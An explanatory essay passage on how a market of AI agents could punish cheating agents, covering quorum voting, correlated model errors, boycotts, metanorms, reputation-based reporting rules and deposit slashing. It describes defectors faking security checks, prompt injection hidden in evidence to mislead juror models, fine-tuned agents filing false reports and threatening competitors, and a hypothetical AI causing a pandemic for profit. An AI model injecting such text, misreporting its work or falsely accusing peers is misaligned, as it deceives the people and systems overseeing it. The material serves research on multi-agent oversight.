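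Agent 12 can also create such a case through prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its evidence as text, so a sentence hidden in a security report can steer a model that should only be evaluating the report. Copies of a model have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so a sentence that works on one copy will probably work on others that read it in a similar setting. Agent 12 can rent the same model, test thousands of wordings in private, and put the best one in the report that every juror has to read. He and Yu suggest that one option is to count agents an attacker can steer as Byzantine, which in this market could mean all 100 agents.

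Copies of the same model may respond differently to the same manipulation, because their owners give them different instructions and tools, and because their outputs are partly random. But the manipulation doesn't have to work on all of them. With 30 defectors on its side, agent 12 stays in the market if at least 20 honest agents fail to vote for removal. If a text has a 40% chance of fooling each honest agent, independently of the others, agent 12 survives about 98% of votes.

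The attack does not always require a lie. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that, in tests on six models, unsupported conclusions drawn from true evidence can survive both a vote and further review. Shared mistakes may also be accidental. If the model's developer releases an update that changes how the model reads logs, every copy that uses the update changes at once.

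### The case for copies

Shared weights also have advantages, and they may be hard to avoid. Some people expect most future AI systems to be copies or near copies of one another, because training a leading model costs far more than running it. Most organisations would therefore rent one, and those that build their own would imitate what already works. If so, the systems will probably be trustworthy or untrustworthy together. A 70 to 30 split would then be unlikely. Nearly all the agents in the market would be honest and need little policing, or nearly all would be defectors, which no vote can restrain.

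The other side replies that one base model can behave very differently after further training for different jobs, and that even identical agents can conflict when they serve different owners. Ye and Steinhardt produced norm-breaking models by further training, which supports the first point. So a market could still be mixed even if all its agents descend from the same model.

Similarity makes it easier for the honest agents to coordinate. Each can predict how the others will read the evidence, and a test of one copy is informative about the rest. Copies also rarely split their votes. The table shows how much this matters when each honest agent is wrong 10% of the time and all 30 defectors vote for the wrong verdict. In the last two rows, copies of the same model always err together, and different models err independently.

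| Honest agents | Guilty agent removed (51 votes needed) | Innocent agent removed (51 needed) | Guilty agent removed (67 needed) | Innocent agent removed (67 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 with independent errors | Over 99.99% | 0.0003% | 7% | Almost never |
| The same, plus a 2% event that misleads all | 98% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Seven models, ten copies of each | 85% | 2.6% | 48% | 0.3% |
| 70 copies of one model | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

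With 67 votes needed, 70 independent agents remove a guilty agent only 7% of the time, because the vote fails if more than three of them are wrong, and on average seven are. Seventy copies of one agent succeed 90% of the time, but they also remove one in ten innocent agents accused. With 51 votes needed, independent agents are far better than copies at both removing guilty agents and keeping innocent ones.

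He and Yu express the tradeoff as two conditions on the quorum q. The quorum must be greater than f + e, where f is the number of defectors and e is the largest number of honest agents that will endorse the same wrong verdict. It can be at most n − f − u, where n is the total number of agents and u is the largest number of honest votes that a correct verdict might lose to error, abstention or delay. Any two quorums must also share at least one honest agent. With 30 defectors among 100 agents, these requirements allow a correct verdict to lose at most four honest votes.

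That limit is severe when agents are wrong 10% of the time. To reach a correct verdict in 98% of cases, the market has to allow for about 13 independent mistakes, so it can tolerate only 24 defectors. If honest agents never misjudged a case, it could tolerate 33, the classical limit.

### How much a mixture of models helps

The best evidence for mixing models comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). One model produced 12 solutions to each problem, and a panel of models from different developers solved the same problem without seeing those solutions. Liu then used the panel's most common answer to pick one of the 12. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% when using the single model's own most common answer and 30% when the model scored its own attempts. No method of picking could have done better than the panel's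 answer, because the remaining problems had no correct solution among the 12.

Mixing models works here because models that are wrong tend to give different answers, so the correct answer gets the most votes. It fails when all the models give the same wrong answer, because the votes then look the same as a correct consensus. Liu found that this almost never happened in competition mathematics, but that it happened on 3% of graduate-level science questions and on 14% of questions in a broad test where most questions had ten options.

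The chance of such a failure is the chance that all M models err, multiplied by s^M, where s is the chance that an erring model gives the most popular wrong answer. If a is the models' average accuracy and ρ the average correlation between their errors, Liu's model gives the chance that all M err as

((1 − a)k / k) × ((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1) × … × ((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1), with k = 1/ρ − 1.

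A verdict of guilty or innocent allows only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and all wrong votes agree. If four jurors are each right 90% of the time and err independently, all four are wrong in 0.01% of cases. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, the formula gives 1.9%.

The marketplace could therefore get more from a mixed jury by asking a question with many possible answers. Each juror could run agent 12's check itself and report what it found, instead of voting on whether the check was genuine. Jurors that got it wrong would then be more likely to give different answers.

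Picking models from different companies isn't enough to make them independent. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the panel's worth fell from 2.2 votes to 1.9. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli's findings are compatible with the mathematics results because Liu compared a mixed panel with repeated attempts by one model, while Kohli compared it with the panel's best member. A mixed panel can do better than repeated attempts by one model without doing better than its best member.

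*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a much larger benefit in an experiment with 500 scenarios of changes to cloud computing systems. A single AI validator approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and a mixed panel approved 0.3%. This improvement can't be credited to diversity alone, because the panel's members also had specialist roles, such as security auditor, and the system adjusted the weight of their votes and let some roles veto a change. A veto suits a panel whose operator chooses the members, but in an open market, a defector that obtained a role with veto power could block every removal.

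Different models can also make the same mistake because they read the same evidence. If the only record of agent 12's work is the log that agent 12 supplied, seven models may be as easy to deceive as one. A buyer that plants a flaw in its own code avoids this problem because it knows the right answer before anyone votes. But it must pay for the test, while every other buyer in the market benefits from the result.

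## Who pays for punishment

A boycott, like a buyer's private test of agent 12, costs those who take part and benefits every honest agent. Suppose the 70 honest agents have correctly judged that agent 12 fakes its security checks, which earns it $100 a month more than doing them would. Each honest agent that boycotts agent 12 reduces agent 12's profit by $3 a month but pays $1 a month more to buy from another seller. Once 34 agents boycott, agent 12 loses $102 a month, which is more than it gains by cheating. If it then starts doing the checks, each honest agent saves $5 a month because less unsafe code circulates in the market.

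The table shows what one honest agent gains or loses each month, depending on what the other 69 do.

| This agent's choice | 32 or fewer others boycott | Exactly 33 others boycott | 34 or more others boycott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott agent 12 | −$1 | +$4 | +$4 |
| Keep buying from it | $0 | $0 | +$5 |

Boycotting is the better choice only in the middle column, where this agent's decision determines whether the boycott succeeds. If the other 69 decide independently, each with the same probability, the chance that exactly 33 of them boycott is never above 10%. That chance is therefore worth at most about 50 cents to this agent, and boycotting costs it $1. So each honest agent keeps buying, and agent 12 keeps its customers, although all 70 would be better off if they all boycotted.

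An agent that follows the norm but leaves the burden of punishment to others is a second-order free-rider. It looks like a good member of the majority because it sells honest work and votes to convict agent 12. The majority argument overstates the number of enforcers by including agents like this one.

### Punishing the agents that don't punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that groups solve this problem with a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. In his simulation, a player that cheated gained 3 points and every other player lost 1. Any player that saw the cheating could give up 2 points to deduct 9 from the cheat, and higher-scoring strategies spread. Punishment tended to die out because players that never punished kept those 2 points, and cheating then became common. When players also punished anyone who had let a cheat go unpunished, the norm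 held.

In the marketplace, the honest agents could stop buying from any agent that still deals with agent 12. Once this costs such an agent more than $1 a month, joining the boycott becomes its better choice in the right-hand column.

Punishing agents who fail to punish also places a burden on the punishers, but this burden shrinks at each level because fewer agents need punishing. If 68 of the 70 honest agents boycott agent 12, only two need to be punished for not joining. If nearly everyone punishes those two, almost nobody needs to be punished for failing to do so. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd showed in 2001 that a slight tendency to copy the majority can then outweigh the small burden that remains.

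Axelrod's solution works only if enough players are willing to punish at the start and players can see who failed to punish. They may be able to see this in a market that settles payments on a public blockchain, where anyone can check who still pays agent 12, unless the buyer uses another account. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in 2005 and found that running it for longer, or slightly changing some of its settings, could reverse the outcome.

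The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that community enforcement can work even in the extreme case where agents meet partners at random and know only what has happened to them. An agent that is cheated starts cheating everyone it meets. If agents care enough about future payoffs, none wants to cheat first, because the cheating will spread and eventually reach whoever started it. Nobody has to volunteer as a punisher either, because under suitable payoffs an agent that has seen the cheating begin does better by joining in than by staying honest.

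This scheme would work very badly in the example's market. If 100 agents meet in random pairs, one cheat turns nearly all of them into cheats within about ten rounds. With 30 defectors from the start, it takes about four rounds. Kandori himself pointed out that a little noise is enough to destroy cooperation.

His other scheme gives each agent a public label. An agent that cheats is labeled "guilty" for a fixed time, during which others may treat it badly, and it must accept this treatment to regain its good standing. An agent that treats a guilty partner as if it were innocent becomes guilty too. This rule is a metanorm, since an honest agent that keeps buying from agent 12 loses its own standing. Online reputation systems are similar, though few mark down a buyer for trading with a badly rated seller. The scheme also requires somebody to keep the labels accurate.

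None of these schemes ensures that the norms a majority enforces will be good. In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled groups whose members punish cheats, those who don't punish cheats, and those who tolerate the non-punishers. Once this strategy is common, it can stabilise any behaviour, even one that doesn't benefit the group, provided that being punished leaves a member worse off than complying and doing its share of the punishing. The 70 honest agents could enforce a minimum price of $50 per security check this way, by boycotting any seller that charges less and any buyer that accepts the offer. Buyers might comply even if they all preferred cheaper checks.

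### Joining only when enough others will

Metanorms help once punishment is common, but somebody has to punish first. In a market where nobody else punishes, the first boycotter loses $1 a month and achieves nothing. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles proposed a way round this in 2010. In their model, members first signal that they are willing to punish, which slightly reduces their own payoff, and they punish only if enough others have signalled too. If too few do, a willing punisher loses only the small payoff given up to signal.

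They also assumed that punishers lose less in total when more members join in punishing a free-rider, because a free-rider who might fight a lone enforcer seldom resists a crowd. Under these assumptions, punishment could spread even when punishers were rare at first, and it raised the group's average payoff. In earlier models, where members punished without coordinating, rare punishers suffered heavy losses and disappeared.

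The honest agents could adopt a similar rule, in which each pledges to boycott agent 12 if at least 34 pledge in all. This removes the left-hand column of the table, because nobody pays $1 for a boycott too small to work. The right-hand column still applies, because once 34 others have pledged, the next agent does better by staying out. That need not matter at first, since 34 boycotters are enough to make cheating unprofitable. But the other 36 earn $1 a month more than the boycotters, and if agents copy whoever earns most, the boycott will shrink.

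Requiring all 70 pledges would end the free-riding, since one missing pledge would cancel the boycott and cost the holdout $4. But it would also let one crashed agent, or one honest agent that believes agent 12's excuse, protect agent 12 indefinitely. Defectors can also pledge falsely, so to be sure of 34 real boycotters despite 30 defectors, the honest agents need 64 pledges, the same margin as in Mao and colleagues' protocol.

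The assumption that each punisher's cost falls as more agents join fits some punishments better than others. If 70 buyers split a $70 test of agent 12's work, each pays $1 instead of $70. In a boycott, each agent pays an extra dollar no matter how many take part.

### Agreeing on what to punish

A pledge to punish has to specify an offence. Suppose all 70 honest agents are willing to boycott, but they disagree about what counts as a violation. Twenty-four boycott sellers that make up results, 23 boycott those that deliver late, and 23 boycott those that secretly pass the work to another agent. Agent 12 makes up results, so it faces 24 boycotters and loses $72 a month, which is less than the $100 it gains by cheating. If all 70 punished the same offences, it would lose $210.

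In Hadfield and Weingast's model of third-party punishment, punishers who act independently need a classification institution, a common source that labels each kind of conduct as punishable or not. It can be as informal as shared custom, and small groups often settle what is punishable in conversation. But as a group grows and its members do more varied things, custom leaves gaps and members disagree about how to fill them. The group then needs an identifiable body whose answer everyone can look up.

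The agents in Hadfield and Weingast's model punish out of self-interest rather than a taste for justice. Punishing shows the others that they still support the arrangement, and they would lose more if it collapsed than they lose by punishing. A ruling is useful to an agent mainly because the agent knows the others will follow it too. That is why Hadfield and Weingast require rulings to be clear, stable, general and neutral, and to rest on impersonal reasoning. An agent that can't predict how the institution will rule can't predict what the others will punish, so it has less reason to punish anything itself.

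The marketplace's operator could play this role by publishing rulings, even if it had no power to remove anyone. It would still have a great deal of influence, because punishment can sustain almost any norm, and whoever writes the list of offences largely decides which norm the market gets.

### Is self-interest enough?

All these solutions try to make punishing others serve the punisher's own interests. Barnett, whose case for AI freedoms appeared earlier, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes have debated how far self-interest can hold a society of AIs together.

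Barnett thinks that well-designed laws could keep most AIs within bounds, however strange their values. An AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips would gain little from theft or fraud, because the authorities might shut it down, and then it would make no paperclips. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy paperclips instead. Barnett cites James Fearon's 1995 argument that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not merely because they want different things.

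Barnett argues that people avoid fraud mainly because they seldom gain from it. When people can gain by cheating, it spreads, as it did when students found that ChatGPT could write their essays. Institutions then change the rules until cheaters no longer gain. The exception is AIs that value stealing for its own sake, which Barnett expects to be rare.

Byrnes thinks that human norms depend on people wanting to act in ways that those they respect would approve of, and that AIs may not have this desire. He estimates that about 99% of people have it. They feel that the norms are right and will punish violators even at a loss to themselves. Most people have also never seriously tried to profit from crime. Byrnes suspects that someone who worked at it for months, as they might at learning a profession, would find opportunities with very little risk.

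In a society where nobody cared about norms, the police, judges and tax inspectors would enforce the rules only while they benefited from doing so. Byrnes would avoid the word "norm" there and ask which rules can survive when the possible defectors include the enforcers themselves and large coalitions whose members would all gain by changing the rules together.

His example is an AI that could expect to double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, even allowing for a 40% chance of getting caught. Bargaining would not prevent this, because the AI can't announce its threat without exposing itself, and a deal made under such a threat would be extortion. Barnett replies that in the near term humans will control enough of the physical world to make such an attack too dangerous, and that later they will be too minor an obstacle to be worth attacking. He adds that AIs may want a rule protecting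 weaker agents, since each can expect stronger models to overtake it. That rule only helps if the stronger models later follow it, which is the point in dispute.

The theory partly supports each of them. Kandori's labels and Hadfield and Weingast's model show that purely self-interested agents can keep punishing, so they don't need to care about the norm. But a market in which nobody punishes can also be stable, in the sense that no single agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, although 40 agents could still change together. Agents that care about the norm would make it much easier for punishment to start. An honest agent that dislikes buying from a cheat as much as losing $2 a month will boycott agent 12 in every column of the table, whether or not anyone is watching.

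Barnett and Byrnes would both expect cheating wherever the likely penalty is too small, but they disagree about how much of a society the penalties can cover. Researchers could test this by running the 100-agent market twice with the same rules, once with honest agents trained to value the norm itself and once with agents that only maximise profit. They would hide some transactions and put some agents in charge of penalties with nobody checking them. If Barnett is right, a reasonable amount of monitoring would make the two markets behave much alike, and closing a loophole would end the cheating that used it. If Byrnes is right, the gap between the markets would last, would be largest among the unwatched enforcers, and would grow as the agents become more capable and have more time to look for loopholes.

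### What language models do when punishing costs them something

The existing experiments don't make that comparison, but several test whether language models will pay to punish and whether punishment helps. Most use the public goods game, in which each player receives tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns the most by contributing nothing.

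In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, so if all seven shared one pot, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. In each round, agents first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or fining one another. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. The agents couldn't talk, and their names changed every round, so a punisher could not build a reputation for toughness.

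The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier study with the same design. Free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer. The human figures for free-riding and choice of group come from the final rounds.

| Players | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0% | 93% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
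| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. As a group, the reasoning models contributed less than the others. In its explanations, o1-mini wrote that because the group without sanctions could not make anyone contribute, it should contribute nothing itself. This is the same calculation as in the boycott table. It also shows a weakness of any market with voluntary enforcement, since agents that plan to cheat can move to one without enforcement.

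These results don't show that reasoning itself makes agents selfish, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, two of the five versions had only a single run, and every model dates from early 2025 or before. The cooperative models mostly rewarded one another in groups with no free-riders, so their behavior is also weak evidence of how they would enforce norms against 30 determined cheats.

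In a human experiment, final-round contributions were 15.2 out of 20 tokens with fines and 3.0 without. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested for the same effect in six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds, and a player could pay one token to take three from another. With fines, final-round contributions were lower at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Calling the fine a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. Three of the six models tended to fine the most generous players, which would explain why fines did little to encourage generosity.

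The models had less to gain from punishment than people did. Human contributions collapse without it, whereas the models' contributions stayed between 8 and 16 tokens. Punishment could still have raised them, but it did not. Teo also found that models trained to follow instructions contributed more at the start than the raw versions of the same models. Some of their cooperation therefore comes from training rather than calculation, so their behaviour is weak evidence for Barnett's claim about agents that follow only their interests.

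The pattern extends beyond one family of models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, and two models never paid to punish. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) let agents spend resources to take away twice as much from another agent, and the effect on cooperation differed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. A market that relies on fines would need to test them on the models it has.

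### Whether agents write punishment into their own rules

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let groups of six agents write their own rules. The agents, all running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, played a public goods game, a trading game or a game of gathering resources on a grid. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two rule changes, which the group decided by majority vote. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. In 29 runs, the group adopted other penalties, such as a 5% deduction for contributing too little, and assumed that the system would collect them. The system had no function for this, so no one collected the penalties.

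This looks like second-order free-riding in lawmaking, since every agent favoured penalties but none offered to impose them. The evidence is limited because only the ten public goods runs, out of 30 in total, let agents pay for a fine. The agents also voted without debating first.

Niranjani and colleagues used an automated search to find rules that raised a group's score. For the public goods game, the search found one rule that told agents to contribute all ten tokens every round and another that told them to spend one token punishing anyone who hadn't. Groups under these rules scored 0.47 on a scale with a practical maximum of about 0.6, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.34 for groups with none. They attribute much of this advantage to punishment.

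Their figures make that doubtful. By the definition in their appendix, agents spent no tokens on punishment in any public goods run. The threat of punishment may have been enough, but agents who simply obeyed the instruction to contribute ten tokens would produce the same result. Another test also suggests obedience. When they changed the game so that every contributed token lost value, groups under the evolved rules kept contributing and ended up with the worst score of the three. Boyd and Richerson's warning about harmful norms applies here too, although these agents kept to a harmful rule without anyone having to punish them.

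Agreeing on a rule can help even when the agents must enforce it themselves. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents harvested a shared stock that regrew between rounds, like a fishery. Agents could give up resources to punish others, learn from how well their peers were doing, and vote on a common norm written in plain language. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

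Groups with neither voting nor learning from peers lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from peers lasted 17.6, and those that could only vote lasted 27.1. Voting alone helped most when agents started with selfish instructions, and those groups lasted 38.2 rounds. Learning from peers may have hurt these selfish groups because the most successful agent in the short run is often the one that overfishes. The result fits Hadfield and Weingast's emphasis on a common standard, but it doesn't isolate the effect of punishment, which stayed available throughout. When Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off in a simpler simulation with ten rule-following programs, cooperation declined rapidly.

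### Making punishment cheap

If agents won't pay to punish, a market's designers can try to make punishment free. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), which builds on Boyd and Richerson's model, contrasts costly punishment with indirect reciprocity, in which agents favour partners with a good reputation and nobody has to give up income to punish. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, an agent also gives up little to punish, because it only has to report a culprit.

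*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) tested punishment by reputation. Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. After each round they rated their partners, and the ratings affected who played with whom next. Rating cost nothing, and agents gave lower ratings to those that contributed less than the rest of their group, but the ratings had little effect on behaviour. Letting the groups talk before each round corrected low contributors nearly six times as strongly as the ratings did. The reputation system excluded fewer than 1% of agents.

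Muralidharan and colleagues then replaced four of the 12 agents with adversarial ones, a share close to the example's 30 in 100. The newcomers' instructions set their standard for a proper contribution at half the group's. If the group had already played 20 rounds, the difference between the newcomers and the rest nearly disappeared within five more. These were mild opponents, small models that started with lower standards and then conformed, whereas Agent 12 makes $100 a month by not conforming.

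A market could also pay its punishers with the defector's money. If agent 12 has deposited $100 as security, the market can confiscate it and divide it among the agents that boycott. If all 70 take part, each receives about $1.43, more than the $1 that a month's boycott costs. For that month, joining is the better choice in every column of the table, even for an agent that cares only about profit. But the market confiscates the deposit of any seller found guilty, so agents could earn the same $1.43 each by convicting an innocent seller who had deposited $100.

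## Punishing the right agents

A procedure for punishing cheats also gives cheats a way to attack honest competitors. A cheat that drives out a rival with a false complaint can take over the rival's customers, and it gains even more if it receives a share of the rival's deposit.

Punishment can also fall on the wrong agents without any such plan. In Teo's public goods games, some of the models fined the most generous players. People sometimes do this too, often in revenge for fines from those players. But revenge can't explain the behavior of the models that did this most, because they were already doing it in the first round, before anyone had been fined.

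Ye and Steinhardt studied false accusation directly in their three simulated markets. The marketing agents earned a point for each vote from 64 simulated users. Pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and the one that more users preferred earned a point. The fishing fleets shared a lake of 3,000 fish, which they could wipe out by overfishing. The norms came from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. The marketing and chatbot runs had 16 to 64 agents, and the fishing runs had 4 to 20. Half of the agents were good and half were bad, and each run lasted 15 rounds. Under the simplest rule, any report of a violation removed the accused agent.

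The bad agents were Qwen models with the harmful training described earlier, and the good agents had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. Neither set of examples involved these environments or reporting. Even so, in the marketing and chatbot runs, a much larger share of reports were false among the bad agents than among the good ones. The rule also removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One bad agent justified a report by reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition".

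In the fishing runs, the same kind of bad agent mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because a fishing fleet suffers most from fleets that overfish, so it has a reason to report them, whereas a marketing agent benefits from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. In rare cases, bad agents also pressured a competitor by threatening to report it.

Agents made bad by instruction were less selective. When Ye and Steinhardt told fishing agents to win at all costs, without mentioning reports, false reports eliminated most of the agents within three rounds. The main findings held for a second family of models, and more training on bad examples produced more false reports. Adding competitors made no clear difference to false reporting.

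### Four repairs to the reporting rule

Ye and Steinhardt tried a rule they call Naive, which removes every reported agent. They also tried four others, each meant to fix a fault in the one before.

Under Checked, a small language model reviews the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reasons, and the platform removes the accused only if the model finds with high confidence that the agent broke a norm. Most false reports fail, but the reporter faces no penalty and can file another one next round. The platform also has to run the model on every report.

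Backfire removes the reporter from the market if the checker rejects its report. This discourages agents from filing many false reports, but it also removes a good agent after one honest mistake, or after the checker wrongly rejects one of its reports.

RepVote therefore looks at an agent's whole record as a reporter, which it sums up as a reputation ρ:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker has upheld, and f is the number it has rejected. The constants α and β set a newcomer's starting reputation, which is 2/3 when α = 2 and β = 1. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the checker checks the accusation once that score reaches 2/3. A newcomer can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same agent. After the check, the platform updates the reputation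 of everyone who reported the accused and resets the score.

RepVote lets agents launder their reputations. An agent that files two valid reports for every false one can keep its reputation at 2/3 forever. EscRepVote closes this gap by making each false report more expensive than the last:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Ye and Steinhardt set the penalty factor k to 3. After one false report and no valid ones, an agent's reputation is 2/(3 + 1) = 0.50 under RepVote and 2/(3 + 3) = 0.33 under EscRepVote. After two false reports, it is 2/(3 + 2) = 0.40 and 2/(3 + 3 + 6) = 0.17. The agent then needs four upheld reports to return to 2/3 under RepVote and 18 under EscRepVote. Out of 300 reports, a defector that keeps its reputation at 2/3 or higher can file 100 false ones under RepVote but only nine under EscRepVote.

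Each false report gives the checker another chance to remove an innocent agent by mistake. If the checker wrongly upholds 5% of false reports, 100 of them remove about five innocent agents, while nine remove fewer than one on average. Each wrongly upheld report also improves the liar's reputation, because it counts as valid.

A defector can best exploit EscRepVote by filing all its valid reports first and saving the false ones for when they are worth the most. *MiniRep* (2026) tested a related strategy against a different reputation system, which weights agents' answers by their past reliability. Some malicious agents behaved well to build a reputation and then attacked on every later task. Across all the attacks tested on mathematics problems, the system beat every rival method in 84 of 112 conditions, so an agent's record is still informative even though defectors can exploit it.

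The limits on laundering also depend on the defector acting alone. Four agents that have each fallen to 0.17 can report the same target and together reach 2/3, which is enough for a check.

### No rule won everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule by comparing the share of norm-breakers it removed during a run with the share of compliant agents it removed. Removing agents at random would score 1. They used 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with four kinds of bad agent. One kind was trained and the other three were prompted, with prompts ranging from "win at all costs" to open instructions to abuse the reports. The first three columns of figures are for the trained bad agents.

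| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score in 12 settings | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

Backfire won five settings, more than any other method. In all five, the prompt hinted at abusing the reports or openly asked for it, and agents prompted this way file so many false reports that Backfire soon removes them. Against the trained chatbots, Backfire did worse than random removal. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and always did much better than random removal, so it is the safer choice for an operator that doesn't know what kind of defector it will face. In eight settings, it also needed less checking than Checked.

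Small differences in the table mean little. EscRepVote scored 2.76 on the marketing test with eight runs, but 3.40 when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the test with four.

The main limitation for the majority argument is that every rule except Naive relies on a checker outside the group. The agents make accusations, but the platform's model decides who is guilty. The experiment is therefore evidence that peer reporting can work under an outside judge, which is a weaker claim than that a majority can govern itself. A defector could also attack the judge, for instance with text written to mislead it, but Ye and Steinhardt did not test this.

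Training or prompting also fixed each agent as good or bad before the run began. Removal could separate the good agents from the bad ones, but the results don't show whether the prospect of removal would deter an agent that, like agent 12, cheats only when it benefits from it.

### A majority of the witnesses

The 70 honest agents could try pooling their ratings instead of relying on a judge. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulated agents that rate one another and found that false bad ratings did almost no harm while liars were a minority of the raters, but that the system failed abruptly once they became a majority.

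Even when only 30 of 100 agents are defectors, they can be a majority of one seller's raters, which is the majority that counts. If five agents drawn at random from the rest of the market rate an honest seller, there is about a 16% chance that at least three are defectors. But defectors will choose their targets, and three of them can each buy a cheap translation from a new competitor and outvote its two honest customers.

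A boycott makes the evidence even scarcer. In the same simulation, a liar with a bad reputation received few requests, so it earned few new ratings. As its old ratings faded, buyers gradually returned, and it cheated them until new ratings exposed it. Buyers that kept sending some work to badly rated agents caught nearly all the liars, but this method requires someone to pay for that work.

### Evidence that needs no vote

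All these methods rely partly on who makes an accusation, but some offences can be proved by evidence alone. In the split vote described earlier, each of the 30 defectors sent one vote to half of the market and the opposite vote to the other half. If agents must sign their votes, two conflicting votes signed with the same key prove the offence. Only the holder of the defector's secret key could have signed both, so it doesn't matter whether the accuser is honest, popular or a competitor.

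Paying a bounty for convicting an agent is dangerous if the jury can convict on a false story. Requiring evidence signed by the accused agent also solves this problem, because nobody can forge the signature to earn the bounty.

*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) describes a system of penalties built on this principle for the Ethereum blockchain. Participants called validators deposit money and vote on which version of the shared record is final. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint in the record to a later one, and a link needs the support of validators holding at least two thirds of all deposits. A validator must not cast two different votes for the same position in the record, or a vote whose span lies inside that of another of its votes. Anyone who finds two votes that break either rule can submit them. The system then confiscates the offender's whole deposit,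 a penalty called slashing, and pays the finder a small fee.

Buterin and Griffith proved that if two conflicting checkpoints both become final, validators holding at least a third of the deposits must have broken one of these rules, a property they call accountable safety. The marketplace can use the same idea. Suppose each of the 100 agents deposits $100 and a verdict needs 67 signed votes. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 agents, which normally prevents conflicting verdicts. If "remove" and "keep" both pass anyway, the agents in both groups can be identified by their signatures, and together they forfeit at least $3,400.

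The two signatures prove what an agent did but not why. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) note in *Too Late to Slash* that validators often lose money through carelessness, such as running two copies of their software with the same key. Ethereum allows for this by making the penalty depend on how many others offend. According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, an offender first loses up to one ether. Halfway through its 36-day exit, it pays a second penalty that is larger if many validators were slashed around the same time.

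Punishing agents more harshly when many offend at once is sensible if accidents are isolated and attacks are coordinated. This assumption may not hold in a market of AI agents, because a faulty update to a shared model could make 70 honest agents sign conflicting votes on the same day, and they would be punished as if they had conspired.

### When the proof comes too late

A proof of guilt is of little use if the culprit has already withdrawn its deposit, so Casper holds a departing validator's money for about four months. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) worked out when attackers can be punished in time without hurting honest participants. Somebody must have evidence that identifies culprits, all honest participants must see it before the culprits cash out, and they must then agree on everyone's new balance. The table shows the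 share of the voting resource, such as stake, at which attackers can escape punishment.

| Message delays | Honest participants | Attackers can escape with |
|---|---|---|
| Known maximum | May go offline | Half or more |
| Uncertain | Always online | A third or more |
| Known maximum | Always online | Two thirds or more |

When honest agents may go offline, defectors need only half of the market to make punishment unreliable. Suppose the defecting half stops talking to the honest half, privately keeps its own record as if the others had all gone offline, and later publishes it. An agent that joins afterwards sees two complete histories, each consistent with an honest group that heard nothing from the other, so any penalty it supports could just as easily fall on the honest half.

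When message delays are uncertain, attackers with a third of the stake can use the trick described earlier to lead two honest groups to conflicting decisions while messages between the groups are slow. By the time the groups compare records, the attackers have sold their stake.

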